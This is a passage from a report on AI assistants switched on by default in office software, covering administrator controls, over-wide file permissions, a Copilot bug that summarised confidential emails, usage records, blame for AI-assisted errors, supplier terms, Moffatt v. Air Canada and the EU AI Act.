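| Users | Who has the assistant | Parts of it that depend on a different licence or setting |
| Files | What the assistant may read for each person | Files that somebody shared too widely years ago |
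| Personal controls | What a user or meeting organiser can stop | Everybody else's use |
| Records | What the organisation keeps about questions and answers | Whether anybody checked the answers |

### Removing the app

An administrator can refuse the app that Microsoft installs automatically, but the assistant's chat feature, Copilot Chat, also appears in Outlook, Teams and the web browser. In September 2026, *Disabling Copilot Chat and Work IQ Chat* (Asböck, 2026) reported that Microsoft now lets administrators disable the chat altogether by restricting the Copilot app to certain users or groups. Everyone else then loses Copilot Chat in the app and in Outlook. Earlier that year, the chat was switched on by default for members of the Swiss Parliament, and there was no explicit control for it.

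The result is a little untidy. In organisations that have not moved to Microsoft's newer app management system, people still see Copilot Chat in Teams but can't use it. Asböck also found error messages where Microsoft seemed to have overlooked a program's connection to Copilot. Clerks in the accounts office who saw such messages would ask the office manager what was wrong, so it would help to tell the clerks about the change beforehand.

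If the app stays, administrators still need to decide how to set some of its policies. According to Microsoft's policy guide (2026), leaving two of them blank lets people browse the web inside Copilot and lets the app keep updating its components. A third policy covers Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails, schedule meetings and create documents. If that policy is blank, each user decides whether Cowork may act on their behalf.

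If the Cowork policy is left blank, the clerk decides, whereas a blank setting at GitHub applies the supplier's default to everyone. That may suit an experienced user, but a new clerk could give an agent permission to act before anyone at the firm has discussed it. Microsoft also lists the policy for Windows only, so it would not cover a clerk on a Mac.

### Turning features off program by program

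Google gives administrators separate switches for Gemini in Gmail, Meet and Chat, and one switch that covers Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides. All of them are on by default. Google warns that if administrators turn Gemini off in Drive and Docs, a user can still ask Gemini in Gmail about a Sheet they own.

Suppose the accounts office keeps its clients' bank details in a Google spreadsheet, and the manager turns Gemini off in Drive and Docs to protect them. The panel beside the spreadsheet disappears, but a clerk who owns the file can still open Gmail, ask Gemini for a client's account number and get an answer. These switches only control where people can use Gemini, so using them to keep it from reading the spreadsheet would presumably mean turning it off in every program that offers it, including the ones where the manager had no objection to it.

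Google has separate switches for the Gemini app, the research tool NotebookLM, its video program and automatic meeting notes. An administrator who finds one and turns it off could easily believe that all the AI features are off.

Small firms may not have the program-by-program switches. As of March 2026, Google listed them for its Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus plans and several education plans, but not for the Business plans that a 40-person office would normally buy. Business customers do have some of the broader controls, such as turning off the Gemini app or Workspace's "smart features".

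This gap has existed since the bundle began. In early 2025, Schoon reported in *Most Google Workspace admins can’t disable Gemini without talking to support* that many administrators could find no off switch, including some with Enterprise plans. Google's support staff could unlock a hidden menu for them, even on cheaper plans. The report relies on what administrators said online, so it is hard to say how many customers were affected. Those who were had to contact support to refuse Gemini, which had arrived without any action on their part.

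### Choosing who has it

Both suppliers let an administrator choose different settings for different groups of staff. Google's program switches can apply to a department or to a group, and the group's setting overrides the department's if they conflict. On a plan that has these switches, the accounts office could leave Gemini on for four clerks and turn it off for the rest, which would give the office much of the pilot that the update skipped.

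Microsoft users' access to Copilot also depends on their licence. Copilot Basic comes with ordinary subscriptions, while Copilot Premium costs extra and works with much more of the organisation's data. Redmond (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, puts the number of paid licences at over 30 million, or about 6.75% of Microsoft 365's installed base, so most office workers have Basic at most.

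Administrators can also restrict only the chat for Premium users. Asböck describes an option that removes the chat's access to most of the organisation's data, leaving it to answer mainly from the web. Everything else in the licence keeps working, including Copilot in Word and Excel and its meeting summaries, so this option would not keep AI away from confidential discussions in meetings. The chat also labels these users as Basic, although they have Premium features elsewhere, and Asböck expects them to ask their help desks why.

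Some settings give less choice. Microsoft's Enhanced Personalization, which is on by default, builds a picture of how each person works. Until recently it relied on data such as people's Copilot chats and job profiles. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) reports that for Premium users it now also draws on their emails, Teams chats and meeting transcripts. Microsoft says it uses this data only to personalise Copilot for that user and does not share it with others.

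An administrator who accepted the old version but dislikes the new one can't remove only what was added. She must turn off all personalisation, for everyone or for a chosen group. To exclude a group, she has to send a command to Microsoft's systems, which an office manager may never have done. The change takes a few hours. Topedia Blog found that Copilot then no longer uses what it had remembered about a person, but still uses their work content to answer questions.

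Cowork shows that finer control is possible. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Announces General Availability of Copilot Cowork* (2026), Microsoft released it in June 2026 switched off. Administrators decide when to enable it and who gets it, and can limit spending for the whole tenant, a group or one person. Microsoft charges for Cowork by use, on top of the licence, so it probably chose this default partly to avoid complaints about bills for an agent customers had never turned on. Suppliers have less reason to ask first when a feature costs the customer nothing extra, although its mistakes can do just as much harm.

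### Files that nobody knew they could open

Microsoft's main assurance about data is that the assistant works within each user's existing permissions. Microsoft's *Application card* says this about Cowork, for example. If a clerk can't open the payroll file, Copilot should not be able to read it for her.

But permissions are often far wider than anyone intended. Redmond, a longtime writer on Microsoft's office software, recalls that customers had years of "digital debris" and a "jungle" of unmanaged permissions when Microsoft announced Copilot in 2023, and that confidential files were safe mainly because nobody knew where they were.

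Suppose that in 2021 the accounts office's manager shared the payroll spreadsheet with "anyone in the company" because that was the quickest way to send it to one partner. For five years, every clerk has had permission to open the file, but none has known it exists. Then the office gets an assistant that searches everything a person may open. If a clerk asks it what a bookkeeper usually earns because a client wants to know, she could get an answer based on her colleagues' salaries.

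The office had been relying, without knowing it, on the fact that most people don't go looking for the payroll. It loses that protection once the assistant does the searching, even though it is fair to say that the assistant did nothing wrong and that the clerk could have found the file with an ordinary search.

The remedy is to find the files that too many people can open and restrict access to them. Redmond says that customers now have a range of tools for this, and advises them to tighten access and limit what AI can reach as they prepare for Copilot. An office that decides to buy an assistant can do this work first, but one that receives it in an update has only the opt-out window, which may be too short to correct five years of careless sharing.

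Permissions also don't control what leaves the organisation. If web search is on, Copilot turns parts of people's requests into queries for services such as Bing. In a guide to recommended settings, Microsoft (2026) advises customers to enable web search because it makes answers more current. That is useful, but a clerk who asks about a client's tax dispute might not expect any of her question to reach a search engine.

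### Confidential emails in Copilot's summaries

For more sensitive material, an administrator can add a *sensitivity label*, such as "Confidential", and a *data loss prevention policy*, which sets out what programs may do with labelled material. The policy can prohibit Copilot from using confidential emails even when the user is allowed to read them.

That rule failed in early 2026. Willing's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* quotes a notice to administrators (CW1226324) in which Microsoft said Copilot Chat was "incorrectly" processing emails with a confidential label. It was summarising them even where customers had set up a policy to prevent this. ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* traces the problem to an error in Microsoft's code that affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft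 admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* adds that inboxes were unaffected.

The fault came to light on 21 January. Microsoft began rolling out a fix in early February and had not finished by mid-February, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails*. Microsoft had not disclosed how many organisations the fault affected. It later told Windows Report that it had deployed the fix to business customers worldwide (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*).

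Microsoft also said that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This seems right, because users had written the affected emails themselves, and it makes the fault less serious than some headlines suggested.

But the customers had set up the rule to keep AI from processing certain material at all, perhaps because they had promised a client that they would. It was not meant to stop people reading their own emails. Sent emails often quote the messages they answer, so clients' words could have ended up in the summaries too. Because a summary is a new piece of text, colleagues who see it pasted into a chat may have no way of telling that it came from a confidential email.

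An administrator who checked the settings during those weeks would have found the labels and the policy set correctly. The only way to discover the fault was to test Copilot on a labelled email. An office that depends on such a rule could keep a harmless email marked confidential in each folder and ask Copilot to summarise each one once a month. The test has to include every folder, because testing only the inbox would have missed this fault.

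### The European Parliament switches the features off

In February 2026, the European Parliament disabled the built-in AI features on official devices because its IT department could not say for certain what data they sent off the devices. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and web page summaries as disabled. Email, calendars and other everyday programs stayed on.

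Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* quotes the support desk's explanation to staff. Some features used cloud services for tasks the device could have handled itself, and the department was still assessing how much data the suppliers received. Until that was clear, it was "considered safer to keep such features disabled".

Reports differ on which devices were involved. Computing mentions laptops and tablets, while The Next Web says tablets and smartphones. The Parliament would not name the manufacturers or operating systems, so other organisations can't copy its settings, but they can apply its reasoning, which doesn't require proof that a feature is dangerous. The IT department didn't know where the data went, so it disabled the features until it could find out.

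The measure was temporary and covered only features the department had not finished assessing, so it seems unfair of The Next Web to call it a paradox that an institution which regulates AI should be wary of using it. The measure's weakness is that it applied only to official devices, so a member who wanted a long email summarised could still forward it to a personal phone. The Parliament evidently saw this, because it also advised members to review the AI settings on their own devices and to keep work emails away from AI tools that scan content.

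### What a user or meeting organiser can stop

The people in a meeting usually know better than an administrator whether AI should be taking notes. Endicott (July 2026) reported in *Microsoft Teams just made it easier to shut down Copilot* that Microsoft was simplifying the controls for meeting organisers. An organiser can turn off Copilot, Facilitator (a note-taking agent) and Intelligent Recap (which summarises the meeting afterwards).

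The new controls are for organisers who have a licence. If the office manager has one and a clerk doesn't, the clerk may need the manager's help to keep AI out of a meeting the clerk called. An attendee has to ask the organiser to keep AI out, which could be awkward for a junior employee in a disciplinary meeting. The organiser's choice also doesn't stop a guest from recording the conversation with a different tool.

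Users themselves can turn off personalisation, ask Copilot what it knows about them, and tell it to forget a detail. According to Topedia Blog, the personalisation setting is three steps from Copilot's start page. Users who never heard that the feature had started drawing on their emails have little reason to look for it.

A Cowork user also approves each of the agent's actions before it happens, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork overview* (2026). This safeguards against sending an email to the wrong client, provided the user reads the email first. But it relies on the kind of checking that the managers in the study by Wiles and colleagues did poorly. A clerk who has approved 30 correct emails in a row may barely look at the next one.

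### Records of the AI and records of the staff

To find out why somebody paid a credit note as a bill, the office manager needs the software to have kept a record of what the panel showed and what the clerk did next. Suppliers now record a good deal of this. Google says that prompts to Gemini and the text it produces stay with the customer's other Workspace content. Microsoft sells Agent 365, a product for managing agents. In its November announcement, Microsoft (2026) says that administrators on supported platforms can see what an agent was asked, what it did, which tools it used and whether it succeeded.

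This is what an overseer needs. But when a person gave the agent its task, the record of what the agent was asked also shows what that person wanted. A clerk might ask an assistant how to word a complaint about her manager, or what a medical term on an invoice means. Few people would expect the administrator to be able to read these questions.

Records can reveal a lot about staff even if they contain no text. In 2025, Microsoft's *MC1136041* announced that administrators would see how intensively people, including those without a paid licence, use Copilot Chat in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote. Microsoft has hidden names in its general usage reports by default since September 2021, but a global administrator, who has the widest powers in the tenant, can reveal them.

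In November 2026, Microsoft began sorting what people do in Cowork, and what agents do, into a fixed list of activities such as "project scheduling", according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Use Case Classification On by Default*. A connected feature puts a cost and an estimated value on each activity in Cowork. Both are on by default for customers that have at least 50 Copilot licences and belong to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. The accounts office is too small to qualify for now, but Microsoft plans to include smaller customers later.

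The system sorts the work using people's job titles, their use of AI tools, and key phrases from their emails, meetings and documents. Microsoft says that nobody else can see an individual's results, and that managers get only combined figures. It describes the results as "directionally accurate" and not meant for auditing individual interactions. These limits are sensible, but they protect people less in a small team. If only one person in a department uses Cowork, the department's figures are hers, unless Microsoft hides totals for groups that small.

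There are several ways to refuse:

- An administrator can turn off the classification of agents' work, but only for the whole tenant.
- For people's own work in Cowork, she can turn it off for chosen groups, or leave it off unless a person opts in.
- An employee can turn it off for her own Cowork activity in her profile, but not for her sessions with other agents.

If an administrator turns the feature off, classification stops within about a day. Microsoft hides existing results but does not delete them. Microsoft told administrators in its notice that "no action is required". KBY Technologies objects, with good reason, that this is poor advice about a setting that stays on until somebody turns it off.

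Microsoft has been more careful with a similar product. Its Behavioral insights describe how an organisation works, including people's focus time, meetings and collaboration. In late 2025, Microsoft's *MC1173209* announced that they would be off by default for new customers and for existing customers who had never opened them. Those customers have to turn the insights on to use them, so someone must decide to study the staff in this way. Cowork's classification draws on some of the same kinds of information, but in Frontier nobody has to make that decision.

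The same record can be used to oversee the AI or to monitor staff. The office manager is overseeing the AI when she goes through March's credit notes to see how often the panel was wrong, but she is monitoring the clerks if she sorts the same list by clerk to see who works fastest. The distinction isn't always clear, because oversight sometimes requires identifying staff. West Midlands Police had to find out who had used Copilot, and a clerk who misses every error may need help that the manager can't give without knowing who the clerk is.

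One reasonable test is whether the manager could answer her question without names. She can count the panel's errors by document type without them, so the names can stay hidden. If a client has lost money, she may need to know who approved that payment, but not what everyone asked Copilot that month. It also matters whether the clerks know about the records, because people who discover them by accident are likely to stop admitting that they used the assistant, and the office would then hear about fewer of the assistant's mistakes.

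Usage reports can also weaken human checking. Microsoft presents its recommended settings as a way to improve adoption and move customers from an "at-risk" to a "healthy" state. A manager who takes the same view may treat low use as a problem to fix. But the clerk who opens every credit note herself and rarely asks Copilot anything will be near the bottom of the usage report. If the manager tells her to use Copilot more, she will have less time to check the credit notes.

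## Who answers for an error when nobody chose the tool?

Six weeks after the update, a flour mill sends a bakery a $300 credit note for a damp delivery. At the accounts office, which keeps the bakery's books, the invoice panel shows the $300 as an amount due, and a clerk pays it without opening the document. Until somebody notices and the mill returns the money, the bakery is $600 worse off than it should be.

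Several people could have prevented the error. In the accounts office, the administrator also manages the clerks, but the table lists the two jobs separately because a larger company would give them to different people.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | How the panel did in its own tests, and perhaps complaints from other offices | The model, the layout of the panel and the default | More use of its AI, and a reason to raise the price |
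| Employer (the firm's partners) | That they paid for the software | The daily quota, and whether anyone had time to read notices | More invoices for the same wages |
| Office manager, as administrator | That a notice had come, though she may not have opened it | Whether the panel was on, if the firm's plan includes a switch | An hour or two for other work |
| Office manager, as the clerks' manager | That invoices were going through faster | How many payments somebody checked | Better monthly figures |
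| Clerk | The amount in the panel, but possibly not that it came from AI | This one payment | About 30 seconds |

The clerk's name is beside the payment in the ledger, although she could have prevented the error only in her own office, while the supplier could have prevented it in every office that uses the panel.

### Accountability, blame and liability

*Accountability* means having to explain what happened and put it right. *Blame* is the judgement that somebody did wrong. *Legal liability* is a duty to compensate that a court can enforce. People often call all three "responsibility", but they can fall on different people. The office manager can ring the mill, recover the money and explain the mistake to the bakery, even if the worst she did was leave one notice unread. The firm may have to compensate the bakery even if nobody there behaved badly. The partners may blame the clerk, even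 though the bakery would almost certainly claim against the firm.

Accountability does the most to prevent the next wrong payment, because whoever has to explain an error has a reason to look for its cause. But if the partners blame the error on the clerk's carelessness, nobody may check whether the panel misreads other credit notes.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on four barriers to accountability that Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996. One is the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them to account. The others are bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

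In the bakery's case, everyone has a reasonable excuse. The supplier warned customers that its AI makes mistakes. The partners had never heard of the panel, the office manager had dozens of notices to read, and the clerk used the software her employer gave her. The bakery could hear all of these excuses and still not know who will prevent another error.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming a person for "human error" similarly protects the reputation of the technology.

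One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water, when it was losing water through a jammed valve. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error.

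The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, shows how rules can produce the same result. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed over control, and the pilots responded wrongly. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors on that model, but not yet on this plane. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails, that failure is the only fault under the rules. Similarly, a supplier that tells customers to check every amount can treat a misread credit note as normal and the unchecked payment as the mistake.

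Elish also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while showing its operators that it had not delivered the dose. The press blamed the computer. The operators could not have seen the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer by the time the public heard of it.

The clerk is more open to blame than those operators were, because the words "credit note" were one click away. Some blame is fair, just as Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse. But a review that blames only the clerk would miss the quota, the unread notice and the fault in the panel. The office's records may make such a review more likely, since a ledger shows who approved a payment but not what they saw on the panel.

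Elish writes about public perceptions of a few well-known accidents, mostly in the United States, and these cases can't show how often the person closest to an error gets the blame. Senior people can be blamed too. At West Midlands Police, the chief constable faced more public criticism than the employee who had used Copilot. Reporters seldom cover office errors, so who gets blamed for one probably depends on who writes the internal account.

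### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Employers and suppliers often respond to errors like this one by insisting that a person check the output. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such a requirement can make things worse. He reviewed 41 policy documents that restrict fully automated decisions, stress human discretion or call for "meaningful" human input. His argument has three steps:

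1. People can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate.
2. A policy that allows an algorithm as long as somebody oversees it therefore lets flawed systems through, while making everyone feel safer.
3. When the system fails, the overseer takes the blame instead of the leaders who adopted it and the company that sold it.

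His main example of the last step comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and said that facial recognition had not failed, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green agrees that the two officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the suppliers more responsible because they chose to use the system.

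He also argues that even reliable oversight would let leaders avoid responsibility, because critics would find it harder to ask whether anyone should use the system at all. This part of the argument would still hold if new evidence showed that people are better at catching errors.

There are good replies to the first step. Sterz and colleagues think oversight can work when the overseer meets their four conditions. They trace success and failure to the system's design, the overseer and the surroundings, all of which an employer can partly change. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) calls the design of the overseer's job an overlooked part of the problem. On this view, the case of a clerk with a high quota and no information about the panel is little evidence of what people can do under better conditions.

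Green accepts that having people answer first can help, and he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. But he doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem, partly because judging a prediction can be harder than making one. That objection is weaker for invoices, because anyone can read an amount off a page. However, the emissions experiment suggests that errors are much harder to catch when spotting them requires knowing the rules.

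Gaube and colleagues reply to the second step. They treat oversight as one layer of a larger risk management system because it can't deal with every risk. If an employer also tests the tool and limits its use, requiring a human check doesn't have to excuse a bad tool. Green would probably accept this, because he doesn't want to remove people from decisions either. Under his proposal for institutional review, an agency would have to show that people can oversee an algorithm before anyone relies on it.

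His proposal would also let an algorithm make most decisions where little discretion is needed and the algorithm has proved trustworthy. He warns that too much human involvement could make those decisions worse. Ordinary printed invoices might well meet both conditions once somebody had tested the panel on them, but credit notes would not.

Green's third step is harder to apply to a bundled assistant. He wants leaders to answer for their decision to adopt a system, but the firm's partners made no such decision, because the supplier decided to switch the panel on. The partners did decide, or fail to decide, who would read the supplier's notices and how much time the clerks had for each invoice. Green's argument was written for public agencies with power over people's liberty and may be too demanding for an invoice panel, but its main point still applies: somebody should have to justify the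 tool before anyone blames the clerk for how she used it.

### What supplier terms offer the customer

Green describes how Austria's public employment service praised an algorithm for its precision and then, when people objected, called it a mere "second opinion" that staff would review. Suppliers can do something similar by advertising the time an assistant saves while their terms require customers to check its work.

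In its service terms of February 2026, Google warns that the generative AI in Workspace "may provide inaccurate or offensive Generated Output". It also says the output is not intended to meet a customer's "regulatory, legal or other obligations", which presumably include an accounts office's duty to pay its clients' bills correctly. Microsoft tells customers that they "must establish AI governance and oversight mechanisms", such as usage policies, review processes and training. In an older code for its Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft asked customers to "implement meaningful human oversight" where appropriate. Green says policies rarely define such phrases.

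Both companies promise to defend customers against some intellectual property claims. Google's promise covers claims that unmodified output from a paid service infringes somebody's rights. Microsoft makes a similar commitment, provided the customer has not, for example, disabled the safety filters. One of these promises might help if an assistant put a photographer's picture into a report, but neither covers a misread credit note. In its general Workspace terms, dated July 2023, Google also disclaims any warranty that its services are fit for a particular use or free of errors, as far as the law allows.

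This way of dividing the risk is defensible. The supplier chose the data it trained its models on, so it is well placed to judge the risk of a copyright claim. But it can't see whether a clerk opened the invoice. If it had to cover every wrong amount, it would charge careful customers for the mistakes of careless ones.

The case is weaker when the supplier switched the tool on. Google makes the customer "solely responsible" for the actions of AI agents in Workspace, for supervising them, and for deciding whether an agent is fit for the customer's purpose. Those terms are reasonable for a company that has tried an agent and chosen it, but Google's definition also covers agent features within Workspace generally, so a customer can accept these duties before a feature exists. If the accounts office had similar terms and an update let the panel make payments, the firm would be responsible to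 the supplier for judging an agent that nobody there had considered.

A large company may be able to negotiate its own terms. Google's online terms do not apply to customers who have signed a separate agreement with it, but a 40-person office will usually have clicked "accept". Either way, the terms apply only between the supplier and the office. The bakery, which hired the office to do its books, never agreed to them.

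### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for its website's chatbot in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

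Moffatt spent C$1,630.36 on flights there and back and applied for the refund six days after the death. The following February, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. But the airline still refused the refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and had carelessly made a misleading statement, and that relying on it was reasonable and had caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website". It also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt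 C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

A business can't treat its software as a separate party, and this part of the ruling carries over most easily. The tribunal did not ask who had built the chatbot or how the airline came to have it, and Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot's nature. An accounts office that told the bakery "our supplier switched it on" would probably do no better than Air Canada. The closest parallel would be a clerk sending a client a reply, drafted by an AI assistant, that gives the wrong payment deadline. The client would have relied on a statement from the firm, as Moffatt relied on one from the airline.

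The misread credit note is a less direct match, because the panel misled the clerk rather than the bakery. The bakery would complain that the firm had done its books badly, and might not need to mention AI.

The decision is a poor guide to whether the office could then recover the money from its supplier. Moffatt was a consumer who had no reason to doubt the chatbot, whereas the office is a business whose supplier had warned it about errors. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but failed to give the tribunal a copy of them, a mistake that a software supplier would be unlikely to repeat. Other courts may also reason differently, because this was a small claim decided from written submissions.

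### Is leaving a default in place a decision?

Whether the employer chose the panel matters more when dividing responsibility between the employer and the supplier. One view is that the employer did choose it, because it had the authority to refuse, received a notice and had five weeks to act. Similarly, a company that lets its insurance renew automatically has kept the insurance, even if nobody there thought about it. If silence did not count as a choice, a firm could avoid responsibility by never opening its notices, and a firm that read them and left a feature on would be worse off than one that ignored them.

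The opposing view is that a company has not decided anything unless someone there knew there was a decision to make. An automatic renewal continues something the company once chose, but the panel was new. If silence counts as consent, the supplier can make its customers' decisions for them by choosing the default. Some customers who stayed silent may even have meant to refuse, as with GitHub's blank settings.

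Both views are partly right. The firm did not decide that the panel was suitable for credit notes, and nobody should treat its silence as evidence that it did. But it left the job of reading notices to someone who had no time for it, and the partners can fairly be held responsible for that even though they did not choose the panel. If they never told the clerk what to check, they are in a weak position to tell her that checking was her job.

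How much they should answer for depends partly on the notice. An office can have notice under its contract even if nobody there knows about the change. Microsoft counts notice as given from "the date it is made available by Microsoft", whether or not anyone opens it. It may also download software updates "with or without notice". Under its 2023 terms, Google promises to tell customers about changes with a material impact only if they have subscribed to hear about them. Such rules make it certain for a supplier when a contractual period begins, but they can't show that an administrator knew anything. Even if she reads a notice, she may learn only that a feature is coming, and nothing about credit notes.

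With a longer opt-out window, a customer's silence is stronger evidence that they accept the feature, provided someone is there to opt out. A 28-day window can open and close between a contractor's monthly visits. The customer can refuse the feature during the window but may not be able to test it, since it may not work until the window ends. An administrator who has never seen the panel can make only a rough guess about whether the clerks will rely on it.

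Responsibility depends heavily on whether an organization has technical staff. If a bank has a team that reviews every notice and the team leaves a feature on, it is fair to treat that as a decision. If the team missed the notice, somebody failed to do a job the bank had assigned. An accounts office that relies on a contractor has less to answer for, although it could have paid the contractor for an extra hour. If a small firm's plan has no off switch, the firm can refuse the feature only by changing its accounting software, so its failure to object is almost no evidence of what it wanted.

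The firm's silence means more once people know about the fault than it did on the day the panel appeared. Suppose the clerk reports that the panel misread the bakery's credit note, and the office manager changes nothing. If the panel misreads another credit note the following month, the manager can no longer say that nobody chose to rely on it. The same is true of the supplier if it leaves the panel on by default after several offices have reported the fault.

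## What does the law ask of an employer whose software changes?

If the accounts office were in Dublin, it would have become a deployer under the EU's AI Act on the Monday the invoice panel appeared, or at the latest when the first clerk copied an amount from it. The Act defines a deployer as an organisation "using an AI system under its authority", and excludes only personal, non-professional use. The definition applies whether or not the organisation chose the system, paid extra for it or knew that it was AI. A feature behind a button is a little less clear, because an employer is arguably not using it until the first member of staff presses the button.

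The Act requires little of the office as a deployer as long as the panel only reads invoices. Its heavier duties apply to certain uses, such as ranking job applicants, and do not begin until December 2027. Data protection and employment law can require more of an ordinary office, and some of that work must be done before a feature turns on.

### The AI Act since July 2026

The current wording of the European Union's AI Act comes from *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed most of the rules for high-risk AI and softened the duty to train staff. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording together.

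| Rule | Who must follow it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy (Article 4) | Every provider and deployer | 2 February 2025, in its softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work (Article 5) | Every provider and deployer | 2 February 2025 |
| Marking AI-generated content (Article 50) | Suppliers of generative AI | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
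| Oversight and notice for high-risk uses such as hiring (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers of those systems | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |

Until July, Article 4 required deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the staff who use AI. They must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", suited to people's training and work. Under a new sentence in the article, no employer has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Lawmakers explained that the stricter duty had burdened smaller firms in particular.

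Under the old wording, a regulator could have asked whether the clerks had learned enough from a ten-minute course. Now the employer only has to show that it took suitable measures. A page about credit notes and a demonstration at the clerks' desks would plausibly be enough for the invoice panel. An employer that did nothing because nobody noticed the update would still break the rule. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, observe that organisations can't meet compliance obligations for systems that nobody has listed. They are writing about unapproved tools, but an unnoticed update creates the same problem.

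The Act does not guarantee the clerk a visible label either. Article 50 requires suppliers to mark generated text, images and sound so that software can detect them, except when the tool only assists with standard editing or barely changes the user's input. Such a mark could help somebody trace a fake photograph, but a clerk looking at the panel would not see it.

Using a meeting assistant could break the Act outright if the software inferred people's emotions from their faces or voices. Article 5 bans this in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons, and the ban covers using such a system as well as selling it. If an update switched on this feature, the employer would have to turn it off, even if its staff were well trained.

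National authorities supervise employers like the accounts office. The European Commission's AI Office supervises most assistants whose supplier, or another company in the same group, also makes the underlying model. Google's Gemini in Workspace seems to fit that description. A national authority would ordinarily supervise an assistant that runs on another company's model. The regulator responsible for a clerk's complaint about the panel could therefore depend on which company made the model, which the screen may not show.

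### From reading invoices to ranking applicants

Ordinary drafting and summarising usually fall outside the high-risk rules because the Act lists high-risk uses in Annex III, and general office work is not among them. The list mostly covers uses that affect people's rights and their access to things they need. A misread credit note can cost a client money even though the use that led to it is not on the list.

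The entry on employment covers AI intended for recruiting and selecting people. It also covers AI for decisions on promotion, dismissal and other working conditions, for allocating tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, and for monitoring and evaluating their performance. Suppose the accounts office advertises for a new clerk and receives 60 applications by email. The assistant that summarises clients' messages can also read the applications, so the office manager can ask it which five applicants look strongest without any new software.

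An employment use can still escape the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk to people, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Article 6 names four situations where this applies:

- the AI performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves something a person has already finished;
- it detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless somebody reviews it properly;
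- it prepares for an assessment that somebody else will make.

None of them is available if the AI *profiles* people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them, such as their performance at work.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) leave the office manager little room to argue that the assistant only prepared a list and that she made the choice. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, reads them as covering tools that materially influence an employment decision even when a person makes it. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that output containing a specific recommendation or evaluation can't count as preparatory. That seems right for a shortlist, since the manager may never open the other 55 applications, and people in the University of Washington's hiring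 experiment mostly followed even biased recommendations.

| What the office asks of the assistant | Likely class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a supplier's email, or read an amount from an invoice | Not high-risk | Annex III does not list it |
| Check a job advert for discriminatory wording | Not high-risk | It does not assess anybody |
| List each applicant's qualifications and past employers | Uncertain | It may be preparatory, if the assistant neither evaluates nor profiles anyone |
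| Score or rank the applicants | High-risk | It evaluates candidates and shapes the choice |
| Compare the clerks' work to decide who gets promoted | High-risk | It evaluates workers' performance |

The advert checker and the ranking tool are examples from the draft guidelines, as listed by the law firm Faegre Drinker. In the rows on summaries, qualifications and promotion, this report applies the Act's wording to the office.

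The last row matters for the usage records that suppliers now give managers. If the supplier's AI uses those records to assess how well each clerk works, and the partners use that assessment to set pay, the partners are using AI to evaluate workers, whatever the records were originally for.

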